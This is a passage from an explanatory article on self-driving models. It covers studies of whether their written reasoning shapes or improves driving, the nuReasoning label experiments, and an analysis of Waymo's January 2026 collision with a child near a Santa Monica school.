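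Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, successors of the model in *Alpamayo-R1*, were the exceptions. They drove best but were among the least coherent, and they would have driven worse had they followed their stated actions. Their written reasoning seems to have little influence on the path. When the researchers hid it from the part of the model that produces the path, Alpamayo 2's rating rose from 5.06 to 5.10 and Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81. When they made the models write nonsense, the paths stayed largely sensible.

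Wagner and colleagues also report that reasoning models did better on these scenes than driving networks that don't write anything. This was true of three of the four driving models with reasoning, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two of the older networks. The writing is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because removing the reasoning changed so little and the models also differ in size and training data.

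All these ratings come from open-loop tests. On simulated drives, they had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop results, so they are a rough guide. None of the scene types involves people who are out of sight. For the ball, the study mainly shows that a mention of a child in the system's text is poor evidence of what the car will do, and that the car may still slow down when the text doesn't mention one.

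### Whether reasoning data improve the driving

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *nuReasoning* that training on explanations helps, even if models largely ignore what they write. They collected 20,000 difficult clips from the logs of Motional, another developer of self-driving cars, and added three kinds of label. Spatial labels describe where things are and how they move. Decision labels explain what the driver did. Counterfactual labels classify other things the driver could have done as safe, unnecessarily poor or unsafe.

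The counterfactual labels come closest to what a network would need to learn that a ball calls for caution. A recording of a driver slowing down doesn't show that keeping her speed would have been dangerous, especially if no child appeared, but a label can add that information. These labels are judgements rather than observed outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed them, and human reviewers agreed with 76 per cent before making corrections.

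Huang and colleagues trained versions of one driving model on the same clips and changed only the labels. They scored each predicted path as

$$\text{NPS}=s_{\text{NC}}\,s_{\text{DA}}\,(0.3\,s_{\text{EP}}+0.2\,s_{\text{Comf}}+0.5\,s_{\text{HL}}).$$

The first two factors measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions and stays on the drivable surface, so a failure on either lowers the whole score. The terms in brackets measure progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver. The total runs from 0 to 100.

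| Reasoning labels in training | Planning score | Average distance from the driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 64.98 | 1.94 m |
| **Spatial** | 70.64 | 1.60 m |
| **Decision** | 70.91 | 1.68 m |
| **Decision and counterfactual** | 72.04 | 1.61 m |
| **All three** | 73.09 | 1.56 m |

None of these versions wrote out any reasoning while driving. Another version, which wrote its decision and reasons before planning, scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per scene. The version with the same decision labels that wrote nothing scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 21 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

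Together with the results of Wagner and colleagues, this suggests that explanations are useful mainly as training material. Learning to predict them probably changes the internal features the model uses to plan, much as PR-Reasoner's training improved a separate planner. The comparison in *Alpamayo-R1* is consistent with this, since it shows that training with explanations helped, but not that the model had to write them while driving.

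Training on explanations of many different precursors might also give a network the practice in chaining facts that the small networks in the text experiments needed, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. They would have to train the model on clips and labels with every ball removed and the other precursors kept, then measure how fast it drives behind a ball.

Part of that test would be difficult because they kept only clips in which something unusual had changed the car's behaviour. This removes dull footage, but it also removes cases in which the driver rightly ignored an object, such as a flat ball in the gutter. A network needs those cases to learn when not to brake.

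The gains may not extend to hidden hazards. The collision part of the score rose only from 94.9 to 96.3, while similarity to the human driver rose from 55.2 to 62.2. Roadworks made up a large share of the clips, and when Huang and colleagues limited them to a fifth of the training data, the full model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. This also made the training set smaller, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from having fewer roadworks clips. The test was open-loop, with other road users repeating their recorded movements.

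### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. NHTSA said the child had minor injuries.

Waymo added that, according to its model of human reactions, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If the model is right, the car's faster reaction made the impact much less severe, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed and is more than five times as high at 14 miles an hour as at 6.

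But the comparison gives the human driver the same starting speed. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly, and some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. For Waymo's car that amount was at least $17^2-6^2=253$, and for the modelled human it was $17^2-14^2=93$. A human who had approached at 10 miles an hour and braked over the same short distance would have hit the child at

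$$\sqrt{10^2-93}\approx 2.6$$

miles an hour. In practice she would have had more room, because she would have covered less ground before reacting, and she would probably have stopped in time. By the same calculation, Waymo's car would have stopped short of the child from any speed below about 16 miles an hour. The published speeds are rounded, and the child would have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived, so these figures are only rough. They do show that a little anticipation can be worth as much as a very fast reaction.

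Waymo's estimate therefore measures how well the car reacted to a visible child, but not whether it should have expected a child to appear. An attentive driver is also not necessarily careful, and many people may drive past that school faster than 17 miles an hour.

Within a week, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into whether the car had been careful enough near a school at drop-off time with children present. Opening an evaluation does not mean that NHTSA has found the car at fault.

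Even a complete record of the car's speed would not reveal what its network had inferred. If the car had slowed from 25 to 17 mph before the child appeared, the cause might have been a school marked on its map, a rule an engineer had written for double-parked vehicles, a network that had learned that people step out from behind such vehicles, or a slow car in front. Waymo wrote in 2018 that its planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, so all of these explanations are plausible. A steady 17 mph would be just as ambiguous, because a network may represent a possible child without slowing the car.

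Waymo could separate some of these explanations by replaying the scene in simulation, as Bansal and colleagues did with the stop sign. It could remove the SUV, then take the school off the map, then clear the traffic ahead, and each time compare the car's speed at the point where the child would come into view. If the speed changed only when the school was removed, the car was not responding to the SUV. If it changed when the SUV was removed, engineers would still have to check whether a hand-written rule caused the change, and replace the SUV with an object that no rule mentions.
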